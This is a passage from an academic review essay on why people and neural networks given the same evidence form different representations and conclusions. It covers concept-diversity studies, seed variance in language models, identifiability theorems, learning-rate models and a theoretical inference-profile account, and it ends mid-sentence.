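Two groups who had not planned anything answered the same memory questions. One group of 88 people had looked at the mazes during an unrelated task, and the other group of 80 had followed markers along someone else's route. Adjusting for their answers only slightly weakened the formula's link with correct recall, from a coefficient of 0.65 to 0.58. But it reduced the link with people's confidence by more than half, and the link with their ratings of awareness by more than two-thirds. Looking and moving thus seem to account for much of what people say they noticed,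 but for less of what they can recall.

In another version, people saw an obstacle only when they moved the mouse over it, and the formula predicted which ones they looked at and for how long. The formula also did well against ten other explanations, such as distance from the route. On each of nine measures, removing the formula from a combined model worsened the fit the most or second most of any factor.

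Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good construals. Working out 128 plans to pick a simple one would defeat the purpose of simplifying, and they present the calculation as a standard for judging people's choices, not as a description of how people think. The main results are averages, so they show that what people keep in mind depends on what their plan requires, but not how often two people in the same maze keep different things in mind.

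### One word, several concepts

People usually describe their representations in shared words, which can make those representations seem more alike than they are. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or one politician, then answered them again. Their two answers matched 88% of the time, so they were not guessing.

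Agreement between different people was much lower. The reported average was 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the word. These figures are hard to interpret. On a question with two possible answers, two people picked at random should match at least half the time, even if opinion is evenly split, so the values below 50% can't be simple rates of matching answers.

A second analysis sorts people into groups with similar answers, and creates a new group only when the existing ones explain someone's answers badly. Gershman and colleagues use the same mathematical method to sort events by cause. The analysis allows for people's inconsistency, so careless answers alone should not produce extra groups. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two random people shared a version ranged from 14% to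 70% across the animal words and from 13% to 33% across the politicians.

People were largely unaware of this. On every question, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Their average guess was about two-thirds whether the true figure was near zero or as high as 80%, and it clearly rose only when agreement was higher than that. Even when almost nobody shared their answer, most people believed they were in the majority.

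A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged whether words such as "smart" applied to each animal or politician, found similar numbers of versions. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of this disagreement could come from different meanings of "graceful" rather than different ideas of seals. Similarity judgments are also ambiguous. A penguin is like a chicken in its ancestry and like a seal in where it lives, so two people with the same knowledge of penguins may be answering different questions about them. The study shows that people attach different representations to the same word, but it doesn't show that they formed those representations from the same evidence, because the participants had different experiences throughout their lives.

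In their talk *Idiosyncrasies in Internal Models Predict Individual Differences in Spatiotemporal Neural Processing*, Engeser, Schmitt and Kaiser (2026) describe a study in which people received the same input. They asked people to draw the most typical version of various kinds of scene, then recorded their brain activity while they looked at scenes of those kinds. People with more similar drawings also had more similar brain responses. This correlation doesn't establish that the different expectations caused the different responses.

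### The same training with different random seeds

The PokeWorld networks differed in what they had to predict. Networks can also have the same data, design and training target and differ only in their random seed. This number determines the random parts of training, which usually include the network's initial settings and the order in which it sees the examples.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. A network can get such pairs wrong by treating sentences with the same words as equivalent, and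 the researchers could not tell from the ordinary test which copies would do so. They suspect that training has many solutions that a network with few built-in biases is equally likely to reach.

Those copies all started from the same BERT, already pretrained on a large body of text. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) also varied the pretraining seed. On a similar set of misleading pairs, two copies gave the same answer 88% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 82% if they did not. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) also found that training runs gave inconsistent results on unfamiliar kinds of sentences. It traced this to features of the training data and to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple rules first.

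More recent work suggests that large disagreements between models trained from different random seeds are not typical. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that such models gave to the next word or piece of a word. The models began by giving nearly equal probability to every option. Their predictions then quickly became more alike, quickly diverged, and slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words, which they had seen least often, and words that carry most of the content, where they had the most to learn.

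Their internal organisation can be similar too. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how four seeds of a small language model respond to different patterns in text, and found nearly the same large-scale structure in all four. The structure that handles spacing developed by a different route in two of them. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed averaged 0.061, and in half the cases it was 0.020 or less. But this score is designed to shrink differences near chance level, so it may understate variation among networks that had learned little.

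Other properties still vary widely. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that no tiny change to an image would alter a network's answer, and found that networks trained from some random seeds did much better than others. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did best on one set of test images also did best on a second, with correlations of at least 0.966 between the two sets. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311, so some of the apparent differences between seeds may come more from the choice of test images than from any lasting property of the networks.

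### When the data fix the latent variables

Comparing networks trained from different seeds shows how often they agree, but sometimes it is possible to prove that they must. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives such a proof for a training method called LeJEPA. The method trains a network to give similar internal codes to two related observations, such as nearby frames of a video. A network could do this trivially by giving every observation the same code, so the method also forces the codes to spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

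The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The world has n independent latent variables, written together as z, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. The second observation in a pair comes from z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is independent Gaussian noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. The network sees only g(z) and g(z′), where g is an unknown function that may scramble the variables in complicated ways.
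4. The network's code also has n numbers. Written as a function of the latent variables, this code is h(z), and it has the same distribution as z.

Under these assumptions, the average squared distance between the two codes in a pair, E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², is at least 2(1 − ρ)n. It reaches that minimum if and only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A network that reaches this minimum therefore recovers the true latent variables, except for the direction of the axes.

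The proof splits each number in the code into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts in z. Between the two members of a pair, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ², and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part therefore makes the codes of the two members less alike, and the best code is linear in z. So if two networks started from different seeds both reach this optimum, with codes Q₁z and Q₂z, a fixed rotation converts one code into the other.

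Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only those with Gaussian latent variables have this guarantee. They tested the effect of the data with a simulated two-joint robot arm. A linear formula relating the joint angles to the network's code reached an R² of 0.95 when the angles followed the Gaussian pattern, but never exceeded 0.5 when the arm was pursuing goals. The arm and the camera were the same in both cases, but the goal-directed movements covered a narrower range of positions and broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once.

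A system can do a task well without having recovered the right variables. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) call a world model faithful if it correctly predicts the internal state it will reach after the next observation and never represents two different situations identically. They tested three systems on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Two of the systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards from camera images even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of TD-MPC2 trained specifically for reward and planned with its internal predictions alone, its performance from images fell sharply on two of the three tasks. Two such systems could perform equally well even if their models of the task were different or inaccurate.

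Even a perfect result under the theorem does not determine the rotation, which matters when an agent has to change one thing at a time. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. Suppose the cup is at position 3 and the knife at position 1. One network stores these two numbers, and another stores their sum and difference, each divided by √2, which are 2.83 and 1.41. Both pairs carry the same information and predict equally well. But in the second network, lowering only the first number, from 2.83 to 2.12, corresponds to moving both objects, the cup to 2.5 and the knife to 0.5.

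A training criterion that depends only on the distribution of the codes can't distinguish these two networks, because rotating a round Gaussian cloud doesn't change it. Zheng and colleagues therefore also use each variable's footprint, the parts of an image it affects. The cup's position affects some pixels and the knife's affects others, while the sum and difference each affect both sets. Their method chooses the rotation with the fewest links between variables and pixels. They prove that this recovers the individual variables, apart from their order and sign, as long as no two variables have the same footprint and their effects don't happen to cancel out. The footprint information was already in the observations, so two learners with the same data can end up with different variables if only one of them prefers few links.

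### What more watching can and cannot settle

Further trials could settle the disagreement about the machine. Suppose trials 11 to 15 all succeed. The observer who tracks the last outcome gave that run a probability of 1/18, and the one who believes in a single change after trial 5 gave it 1/462, so the new trials favour the first model by about 26 to 1. The second observer could keep his model by adding another change at trial 10, but he would have to explain why the changes keep coming, and each added change would lower his model's prior probability.

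Suppose two observers both believe in a single change. One thinks a part wore out after trial 5, and the other thinks someone switched off the power. Both expect the failures to continue as long as nobody touches the machine, so they can't learn who is right by watching more failures. They could find out by switching the power back on, because their models predict different results for that action. Like Alice and Bob with their coin, they face non-identifiability, but only because nobody has tried this.

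*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) works out when a system that learns from someone else's actions can fit different models to the same observations equally well. Imagine an operator who always sets a dial to match the current reading on a gauge. One observer thinks the next reading will be 0.6 times the current reading plus 0.2 times the dial setting. Another thinks it will be 0.2 times the reading plus 0.6 times the setting. Since the dial always matches the gauge, both predict 0.8 times the current reading, and both can be right every time, however long they watch. But if the gauge reads 1 and someone sets the dial to 0, the first expects 0.6 and the second expects 0.2.

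The observers don't have to turn the dial themselves if the operator sometimes varies the setting for reasons unrelated to the reading. Zhang and colleagues prove that, given enough variation of this kind, perfect training recovers both the latent variables (again apart from a rotation) and the effect of every action. Their proof assumes linear dynamics, Gaussian noise, observations that lose no information, and a condition that makes the true variables easier to predict than any distorted version of them.

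A little variation in the operator's behaviour is enough in principle, but the model can still make large errors in practice. If the unexplained part of that behaviour has variance σ², a model with an avoidable squared error of δ on the actions it has seen can have a squared error of δ/σ² on freely chosen ones, which is a hundred times larger when σ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues prove that such models exist, but not that training will always produce one. In their simulations, models trained on an operator with no variation predicted that operator's results accurately but predicted the results of other actions poorly. As the variation increased, the errors on other actions shrank, and plans based on the models came much closer to their goals.

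## Giving prediction errors different weight

Two more observers watch the machine's ten trials, SSSSSFFFFF. Both want to know how likely it is to succeed now, and both represent its state with a single number, V, their current estimate of that chance. Each starts at 0.5 and applies the same rule after every trial:

V ← V + α(outcome − V)

A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the part in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of that error added to the estimate. A fast learner with α = 0.5 and a slow learner with α = 0.05 end up with very different estimates.

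| Learning rate | Estimate after the five successes | Estimate after the five failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 1/3 on trial 1, 1/4 on trial 2, down to 1/12 on trial 10 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The fast learner is nearly certain that trial 11 will fail, while the slow learner gives it almost an even chance. The bottom row is the add-one estimate, which counts every trial equally. Its learning rate has to keep falling because each new trial is a smaller share of the total. A constant learning rate gives older trials less weight than recent ones. The last five trials contribute 97% of the fast learner's final estimate but only 23% of the slow learner's, and 60% of the slow learner's estimate still comes from his starting guess.

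If the machine kept succeeding half the time, both learners' estimates would average 0.5 in the long run, but hers would vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.29 compared with 0.08 for his. If the success rate then changed permanently, her estimate would on average move halfway to the new rate after one trial, while his would take about 14. Which learner does better therefore depends on how often the success rate changes.

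### Where a learning rate comes from

A learner can work out a suitable rate from her beliefs about noise. Suppose she thinks a room is at 20 °C, give or take, and represents her uncertainty as a Gaussian distribution with variance w. A thermometer reads 26 °C, and she thinks its readings scatter around the true temperature with variance s. By Bayes' rule, the most probable temperature x is the one that balances the pull of her earlier belief against the pull of the reading:

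(x − 20) / w = (26 − x) / s

Solving for x gives

x = 20 + gain × (26 − 20), where gain = w / (w + s)

This is the same rule as before, with the gain as the learning rate. If both variances are 4, the gain is 0.5 and her estimate moves to 23 °C. Someone with the same prior who thinks the thermometer is noisier, with a variance of 12, has a gain of 0.25, and their estimate moves only to 21.5 °C.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation*, start from an extension of this calculation, the Kalman filter, which deals with quantities that change over time. It adds a variance v for how much the true value drifts between observations, which they call volatility. They call the noise variance s stochasticity. The learning rate and the remaining uncertainty are then

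α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

w ← (1 − α)(w + v)

If v and s stay the same, the learning rate settles at the value where v/s = α²/(1 − α). A rate of 0.5 therefore suits someone who thinks the drift has half the variance of the noise, and a rate of 0.05 suits someone who thinks it has 1/380 of it. (The filter assumes Gaussian measurements, so it applies only loosely to a machine that either succeeds or fails.)

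Volatility (change in the world) and stochasticity (noise) both make outcomes harder to predict, but a learner should update a lot after a surprise that probably reflects change and only a little after one that is probably noise. Piray and Daw point out that the order of the outcomes helps to distinguish the two. Drift makes neighbouring outcomes resemble each other, and noise weakens that resemblance. The two long runs in the shared record look more like change than noise, so the fast learner's larger updates seem more appropriate here.

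The same gain appears in predictive coding, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its model when the predictions fail. Its central quantity is precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Written in terms of precision, the gain is

gain = (1/s) / (1/s + 1/w)

This is the observation's precision divided by the total precision. In this simple case, giving an error more precision just means learning from it at a higher rate.

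### Learning rates in people

In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues tested whether people learn faster when the world is changing. On each trial, 18 people chose between a blue and a green rectangle, and only one colour was correct. In the stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but the more likely colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the people did the volatile phase first.

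People had higher learning rates in the volatile phase. Behrens and colleagues also compared people's choices with those of a Bayesian learner that inferred the volatility from the outcomes. The Bayesian learner predicted 87% of the choices, while models with one or two learning rates fitted to each person predicted 85% and 86% respectively. The margin is small, but the Bayesian learner had no learning rate that the researchers could fit to people's choices. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports a later experiment in which learning rates averaged 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility.

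If beliefs about noise set the learning rate, telling people different things about the same environment should change how they learn. *The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior* tested this using instructions. The results are tentative because the effect of the instructions did not differ significantly between stable blocks and blocks with a reversal, and the reported findings appeared only when the researchers analyzed each kind of block separately.

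Experiments like that of Behrens and colleagues can't vary noise separately from the chance of winning, because each outcome is either right or wrong. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) avoided this limitation with a game in which 2,532 people moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The researchers separately varied how much the bird moved and how much the wind blew the bags off course. On average, people learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger, as they should.

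Only 526 people clearly adjusted in the right direction for both the wind and the bird's movements. Another 349 learned faster in strong wind, as if they mistook the wind's effects for movements of the bird, and 315 learned more slowly when the bird moved more, as if they mistook its movements for wind. People in these two groups would update very differently after seeing the same bag land in the same place. The remaining 1,342 people fell into none of these groups. The researchers required two separate signs before putting anyone in a group, but with so many participants, measurement error may still have misplaced some of them.

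The people who mistook wind for movement scored higher on anxiety and depression, while those who made the opposite mistake scored higher on gambling and related problems. But across the whole sample, people's responses to the wind were not associated with either set of symptoms. The clearer result in the whole sample was that more anxious and depressed people had higher learning rates in general.

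Theories of autism and psychosis use the same idea. One proposal is that autistic people give small sensory errors too much weight and so try to learn from chance variation. Some theorists propose that in psychosis the brain gives unreliable errors too much weight, and others that it relies too heavily on its expectations. Most existing experiments are poorly suited to testing these claims because, as Fang and Piray point out, the usual models let volatility drive the learning rate without also estimating noise. A study that finds one group unusually sensitive to volatility may really have found an unusual response to noise, or a mixture of the two. Fang and Piray's questionnaires covered psychotic-like experiences, but these contributed little to the score dominated by gambling, so the results provide little evidence about psychosis.

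### Good surprises and bad surprises

A learner can also have one learning rate for good surprises, α⁺, and another for bad ones, α⁻. Suppose a machine succeeds half the time, and an optimist uses 0.3 after successes and 0.1 after failures. When his estimate is V, it changes on an average trial by

0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − V) − 0.5 × 0.1 × V

This is zero at V = 0.75, so his estimate will hover around there. The estimate of a pessimist with the two rates reversed will hover around 0.25. On the shared record, their estimates finish at 0.54 and 0.12.

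More generally, if the true chance of success is p, the long-run average satisfies

V / (1 − V) = (α⁺ / α⁻) × p / (1 − p)

The optimist triples the true odds, and the pessimist cuts them to a third. If each lowered both learning rates by the same factor, their estimates would fluctuate less but keep the same averages. More evidence reduces a difference in priors but not this one, because the unequal weights apply to every new trial. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not rule out this lasting difference, because neither learner is conditionalizing.

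Unequal learning rates also affect choices. Suppose people can choose between 50 cents for certain and a gamble that pays a euro half the time. The pessimist values the gamble at about 25 cents and avoids it, while the optimist values it at about 75 cents and takes it. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* describes a 2012 experiment in which people who learned more from bad surprises were more averse to risk.

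In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017) had 50 people choose repeatedly between pairs of abstract symbols. Each symbol had a fixed 25% or 75% chance of paying €0.50. On average, people's learning rates were 0.36 for good surprises and 0.22 for bad ones. But a model with a single rate fitted half of them better, and their separate rates for good and bad surprises were nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.41. The other half had rates of 0.27 and 0.04, so they almost ignored disappointments. In a second experiment, 35 people could lose money as well as win it, and the average rates were 0.45 and 0.18.

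Later work suggests that the weight people give an outcome depends on whether it confirms their choice. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) also examined how people learn about the option they rejected. People gave more weight to outcomes that supported their choice, including bad results for the rejected option. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments in which the bias appeared when people chose freely but not when the experimenters chose for them.

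Someone who picks the same symbol again after it fails may be giving the failure little weight, or may have a habit of repeating choices. In a statistical model that leaves out habit, the repetition will look like unequal learning rates. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, ran a similar task online with 143 people in each version. The estimated learning rates were unequal at first, but the difference disappeared once the model allowed a habit to build up gradually over several choices.

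Sugawara and Katahira then reanalysed two older datasets. In the data from Palminteri and colleagues, the inequality disappeared when people saw only the results of their own choices, and shrank when they saw the results of both options. In the 2012 experiment it remained, but people there learned more from bad surprises than from good ones.

A larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022), covered nine experiments with 363 people. Allowing for habit made the bias smaller, but it remained in most of the experiments and in the combined data. But Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) report in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* that models that include habit can still detect a bias that isn't there. They simulated learners who had equal learning rates and a habit of repeating choices, then fitted the combined model to their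 choices. The fitted learning rates were usually unequal. In one common design, this error took about 7,000 trials to disappear, whereas the experiments they examined typically had 200 to 400 trials per person.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore measured how much false bias to expect in each of ten published experiments and checked whether the real participants showed more. They did so in five experiments, or in four if you measure the bias relative to a person's overall learning rate. The bias also remained in the pooled data, where the two learning rates differed by around 0.1. This is fairly good evidence that people on average give more weight to results that confirm their choices, but the effect is probably smaller than the original studies suggested.

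In a gambling task described in *Learning From Success or Failure?*, the bias remained after a correction for the habit of repeating choices but disappeared when the model let learning rates change over time. Neither model was clearly better, since one fitted 55 people better and the other fitted 54. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* notes that researchers disagree about which kind of surprise people learn more from.

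How much people learn from good and bad news may depend on their experience. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, people learned faster from wins than from losses when the chance of winning was changing and the chance of losing was stable, and faster from losses when the reverse was true. So two people might start a new task with opposite biases if good news had been more informative in one person's life and bad news in the other's.

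A biased estimate can help a learner choose. Suppose two options give a reward 10% and 20% of the time. The optimist's long-run estimates are 25% and 43%, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 18, making the better option easier to identify. With options that give a reward 80% and 90% of the time, the gap shrinks to 4 points, and the bias makes choosing harder. *Three heads are better than two* credits Cazé and van der Meer with proving that unequal rates can separate the values of options in this way. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, let simulated learners evolve in a range of environments. A bias towards good surprises was stable in many of them, while a habit of repeating choices emerged less reliably.

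One brain may contain both kinds of learner. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports signs that some cells make optimistic predictions and others pessimistic ones. According to this theory, the optimistic cells learn quickly from good surprises and the pessimistic cells from bad ones. Together, the cells can represent the whole range of likely outcomes rather than only their average.

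### When one model has to fit different situations

Weights can also depend on the situation in which an error occurs. Suppose a machine succeeds 90% of the time on warm days and 10% of the time on cold days, and there are equally many of each. Two owners ignore the temperature and keep a single estimate V, which makes their models misspecified. One owner cares equally about all errors. She minimises (V − 0.9)² + (V − 0.1)² and gets 0.5. The other has more orders on warm days, so he gives errors on those days three times the weight. He minimises

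3(V − 0.9)² + (V − 0.1)²

and gets (3 × 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.7. They could watch the machine for years without getting any closer.

If both owners kept one estimate for warm days and another for cold days, the disagreement would disappear. Each estimate could reach the true value, 0.9 or 0.1, where its average error is zero whatever the weight, so the weights would affect only how quickly it got there. Weighting errors by situation therefore makes a lasting difference only when a model is too limited to fit every situation, because the weights then determine where it will be wrong.

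Separate estimates for warm and cold days would not correct the optimist's bias, however. With his rates of 0.3 and 0.1, he would settle at about 0.96 for warm days and 0.25 for cold ones. His weights depend on how each trial turns out, so they distort his estimate in every situation. A more detailed model may resolve a disagreement that comes from weighting situations differently, but not one that comes from weighting good and bad outcomes differently.

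The same kind of trade-off arises in neural networks, such as those in PokeWorld, when they have limited capacity or training. Their designers have to decide how much each kind of error should count, even if they just weight them all equally.

Some methods weight errors by how much they affect decisions. Suppose a delivery robot uses one estimate of how far it slides when it brakes. The true distance is 0.9 metres on the tiles by a staircase and 0.1 metres on carpet, and the robot brakes equally often on each. Ordinary training, which minimises the average squared error, would give an estimate of 0.5 metres. But each metre of error lowers the score of the robot's plans by three points near the stairs and one point on carpet. If g is the number of points lost per metre and e is the error in metres, the method minimises the average of (g × e)² instead of e². Errors near the stairs then have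 nine times the weight, and the estimate becomes (9 × 0.9 + 0.1)/10 = 0.82 metres.

The robot would now brake much too early on carpet but at nearly the right time by the stairs. A second robot with the same experience, but a job in which precision mattered only on carpet, would brake at nearly the right time there and much too late by the stairs. Neither robot's model would work well for the other's job. The method also requires knowing in advance which errors matter most. If the first robot's job changed, it would need to learn a new estimate, because the old one was a compromise that suited the old job.

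Prioritized sweeping, an older technique described in the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, applies a similar principle to computing time. The agent stores an estimate of how valuable each situation is. When one estimate changes a lot, the situations that lead to it move up the queue for revision, so a surprising event can set off much more computation than an expected one. Two agents with the same experience but different goals will spend their limited computing time on different parts of the world, and their estimates will be accurate in different places.

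### Weighting rival models

An observer considering several models has to decide how much a poor prediction should count against each. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) studied how people do this by giving 300 Americans a series of puzzles about two bags, each with six purple or orange balls. In one puzzle, Robot 1 would put one purple ball in bag A and three in bag B, while Robot 2 would put five in bag A and one in bag B. The computer picked a robot at random to fill the bags, then picked a bag at random and drew one ball from it. Participants saw the ball and estimated how likely it was to have come from bag A.

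The screen also showed what each robot's arrangement implied about the answer, so participants only had to combine the two predictions. The table shows the results of different ways of combining them.

| | Chance of bag A if the ball is purple | Chance of bag A if the ball is orange |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1's prediction | 25% | 62.5% |
| Robot 2's prediction | 83% | 17% |
| Bayes' rule | 60% | 43% |
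| Best-fitting robot only | 83% | 62.5% |
| Equal weight to both robots | 54% | 40% |

A purple ball is evidence about the robot as well as the bag. Robot 1 uses four purple balls in total and Robot 2 uses six, so purple favours Robot 2 by 6 to 4. Bayes' rule gives 0.6 × 83% + 0.4 × 25% = 60%.

Only 8% of answers were within two percentage points of the Bayesian one. The most common approach, used in 33% of answers, was to adopt the prediction of the robot that better fitted the ball and ignore the other robot. Another 18% of answers gave both robots equal weight, as though the ball carried no information about which robot had filled the bags. A further 12% matched the worse-fitting robot's prediction, which Aina and Schneider attribute mostly to participants misjudging which robot fitted better. More than 40% of participants used the same approach in all seven puzzles, so the errors were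 at least partly systematic.

The average answer was within about five points of the Bayesian one, but few individuals answered near it. Many people who had seen the same ball and the same two predictions gave very different answers, so looking only at the average would make people seem better at combining models than most of them were.

In the table, a person who uses only the best-fitting robot becomes more confident in bag A whichever colour she sees. This is inconsistent, because she could have raised her confidence before looking if either colour was going to raise it. Some participants saw both colours for the same pair of robots at different times, and in half of these cases both answers were on the same side of the 50% starting point. The participants had no stake in either bag, so wishful thinking can't explain this. People still preferred the best-fitting robot in a follow-up study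 where a third robot offered the correct Bayesian answer.

These ways of combining models differ in how strongly they respond to fit. If L₁ and L₂ are the probabilities that two equally plausible models gave to the data, the weight on model 1 can be written as

L₁ᵏ / (L₁ᵏ + L₂ᵏ)

At k = 0, both models get equal weight. At k = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. As k grows, the weight shifts entirely to the better-fitting model.

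The same choice arises with the machine's ten trials. A model with a constant success rate gives trial 11 a 50% chance of success, and a model in which the rate changes once gives it about 18%. Someone who uses Bayes' rule predicts 20%, as before, someone who keeps only the better model predicts 18%, and someone who weights the models equally predicts 34%. If one model continued to fit later trials better, the first two people's predictions would become almost identical. The third person's prediction would still differ from theirs unless the two models came to predict the same thing, because he weights the models equally however well they fit.

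## How the three differences combine and persist

An observer's target, representation and update priorities affect one another. Suppose the machine with the record SSSSSFFFFF also fails on trial 11. The buyer, who kept only the count, had given success a 0.50 chance, so her prediction is off by 0.50. The repairer, who remembers where the switch came, had given success a 0.20 chance, so his prediction is off by 0.20. The same failure surprises her more because she asked a different question and kept a different summary. How far each then revises depends on the weight they give such errors.

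Takahashi joins these differences in a single account, set out in two theoretical papers from 2026. Neither reports an experiment.

### The single intelligence assumption

Both papers reject what Takahashi calls the single intelligence assumption, which combines three beliefs: intelligence is essentially abstract, logical reasoning; this is the only correct way to reason, so people who reason differently must be lazy, badly educated or morally at fault; and properly rational people who receive the same input will reach the same conclusion.

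Takahashi accepts that no research field explicitly holds this assumption, and that it gives schools and institutions a useful common standard, but objects to its effect on arguments. People who firmly expect agreement tend to blame disagreement on a defect in the other person, and so never look for a difference in how the two of them reasoned.

The expectation of agreement also goes well beyond what Blackwell and Dubins or Aumann proved, so one can reject it without rejecting their theorems. Takahashi instead proposes treating disagreement as non-identifiability, in ways of reasoning as well as in models, until there is reason to think otherwise.

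### What can become a target

In the later paper, Takahashi begins with an agent who can't keep or compare everything she observes. She can make a quantity Y her inferential target only if she can build a summary T of her observations O such that

KL(p(Y|O) ‖ p(Y|T)) ≤ ε

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The number ε is the largest loss she can tolerate. If ε is zero, T must be a sufficient statistic for Y.

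Take the question of whether the machine changed. On the repairer's assumptions, the full record gives a change a probability of p = 0.93, while the count alone gives q = 0.58. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence in bits is

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.45

An observer who can keep only the count as a summary can't make this question a target if her ε is 0.1, but she can if it is 0.5. Disagreement can therefore start before anyone has answered anything, because people differ in which questions they can pursue. But the outcome here depends entirely on ε, and the theory gives no value for it.

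A deeper difficulty is that the agent can't apply the formula herself. It compares the summary with p(Y|O), the belief she would reach from the full record, but we assumed at the start that she can't use the full record. A researcher who knows her prior and likelihoods can make the comparison for her, as in the calculation above. The condition therefore works best as an outsider's test, like Ho and colleagues' formula for construals, rather than as a step in the agent's own thinking. Takahashi similarly treats the information bottleneck as a constraint on limited agents rather than as an algorithm that brains run.

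Taken literally, the inequality is also too easy to satisfy. The ten trials contain no information about tomorrow's weather, so an observer's belief about the weather is the same whether she has the whole record or an empty summary. The divergence is therefore zero, and the inequality holds. Takahashi clearly means the summary to carry information about the target, but the formula would need a further condition to require this.

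People may not ask the question even when a useful summary is within reach. The Indonesian seaweed farmers could have sorted their pods by size, but most never did. In Takahashi's account, whether an agent asks depends on its inference profile.

### The inference profile

The profile, θ, describes how an agent uses a world model. In the earlier paper, Takahashi gives it four settings.

**Reference** (R) is the weight the agent gives to different grounds for a conclusion. Each ground i has a score xᵢ between 0 and 1 for how easily other people can check it, and a term uᵢ for its other merits. Its weight is proportional to exp(βxᵢ + uᵢ), where β sets how much ease of checking counts. Suppose a mechanic has a log of the machine's trials (x = 0.9) and a hunch about an odd noise (x = 0.1), equal in their other merits. The two grounds get equal weight at β = 0, but the log gets 92% of the weight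 at β = 3.

**Exploration** (E) is how many hypotheses the agent keeps considering. Takahashi measures this by the entropy, or spread, of the posterior. But two people with the same world model and the same evidence have the same posterior, so any difference in their exploration must come from how they use it. Takahashi compares exploration to temperature, the setting that controls how varied a language model's output is, which suggests how this could work. At a temperature of 2, an agent takes the square root of each probability and rescales, treating probabilities of 93% and 7% as if they were 78% and 22%.

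**Stabilization** (S) is the threshold τ that a proposed revision has to exceed before the agent makes it. The slow learner from the previous section, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a starting estimate of 0.5, proposes a change of 0.025 after his first trial, whatever the outcome. If his threshold were 0.03, his estimate would stay at 0.5 forever.

**Horizon** (D) is how much the agent cares about later consequences, expressed as a discount factor γ. Suppose a repair uses up 10 points now and saves one point a month, starting next month. The savings are worth 19 points to an owner with γ = 0.95, who makes the repair, but only 9 to an owner with γ = 0.9, who doesn't. The two owners agree about every fact, and many people would call this a difference in preferences rather than in inference.

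The later paper reworks the profile. An agent now chooses among packages, each with a target, a way of dividing up the observations, a level of detail and the resulting summary. The profile determines which packages stand out to her, how readily she switches to neighbouring ones, and how firmly she keeps the ones she has. Takahashi defines prediction error relative to a package. This connects the three differences, because an agent can't give much weight to errors about something she doesn't represent.

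### How shared evidence stops being shared

Takahashi distinguishes two levels of disagreement. At one level, two people have the same world model W and the same observations, and reach different conclusions only because their profiles differ. They could in principle remove the disagreement by agreeing on their settings. At the other level, the world models themselves drift apart, because people use their profiles again and again. Takahashi writes this as a loop, where φ stands for the parameters of the world model:

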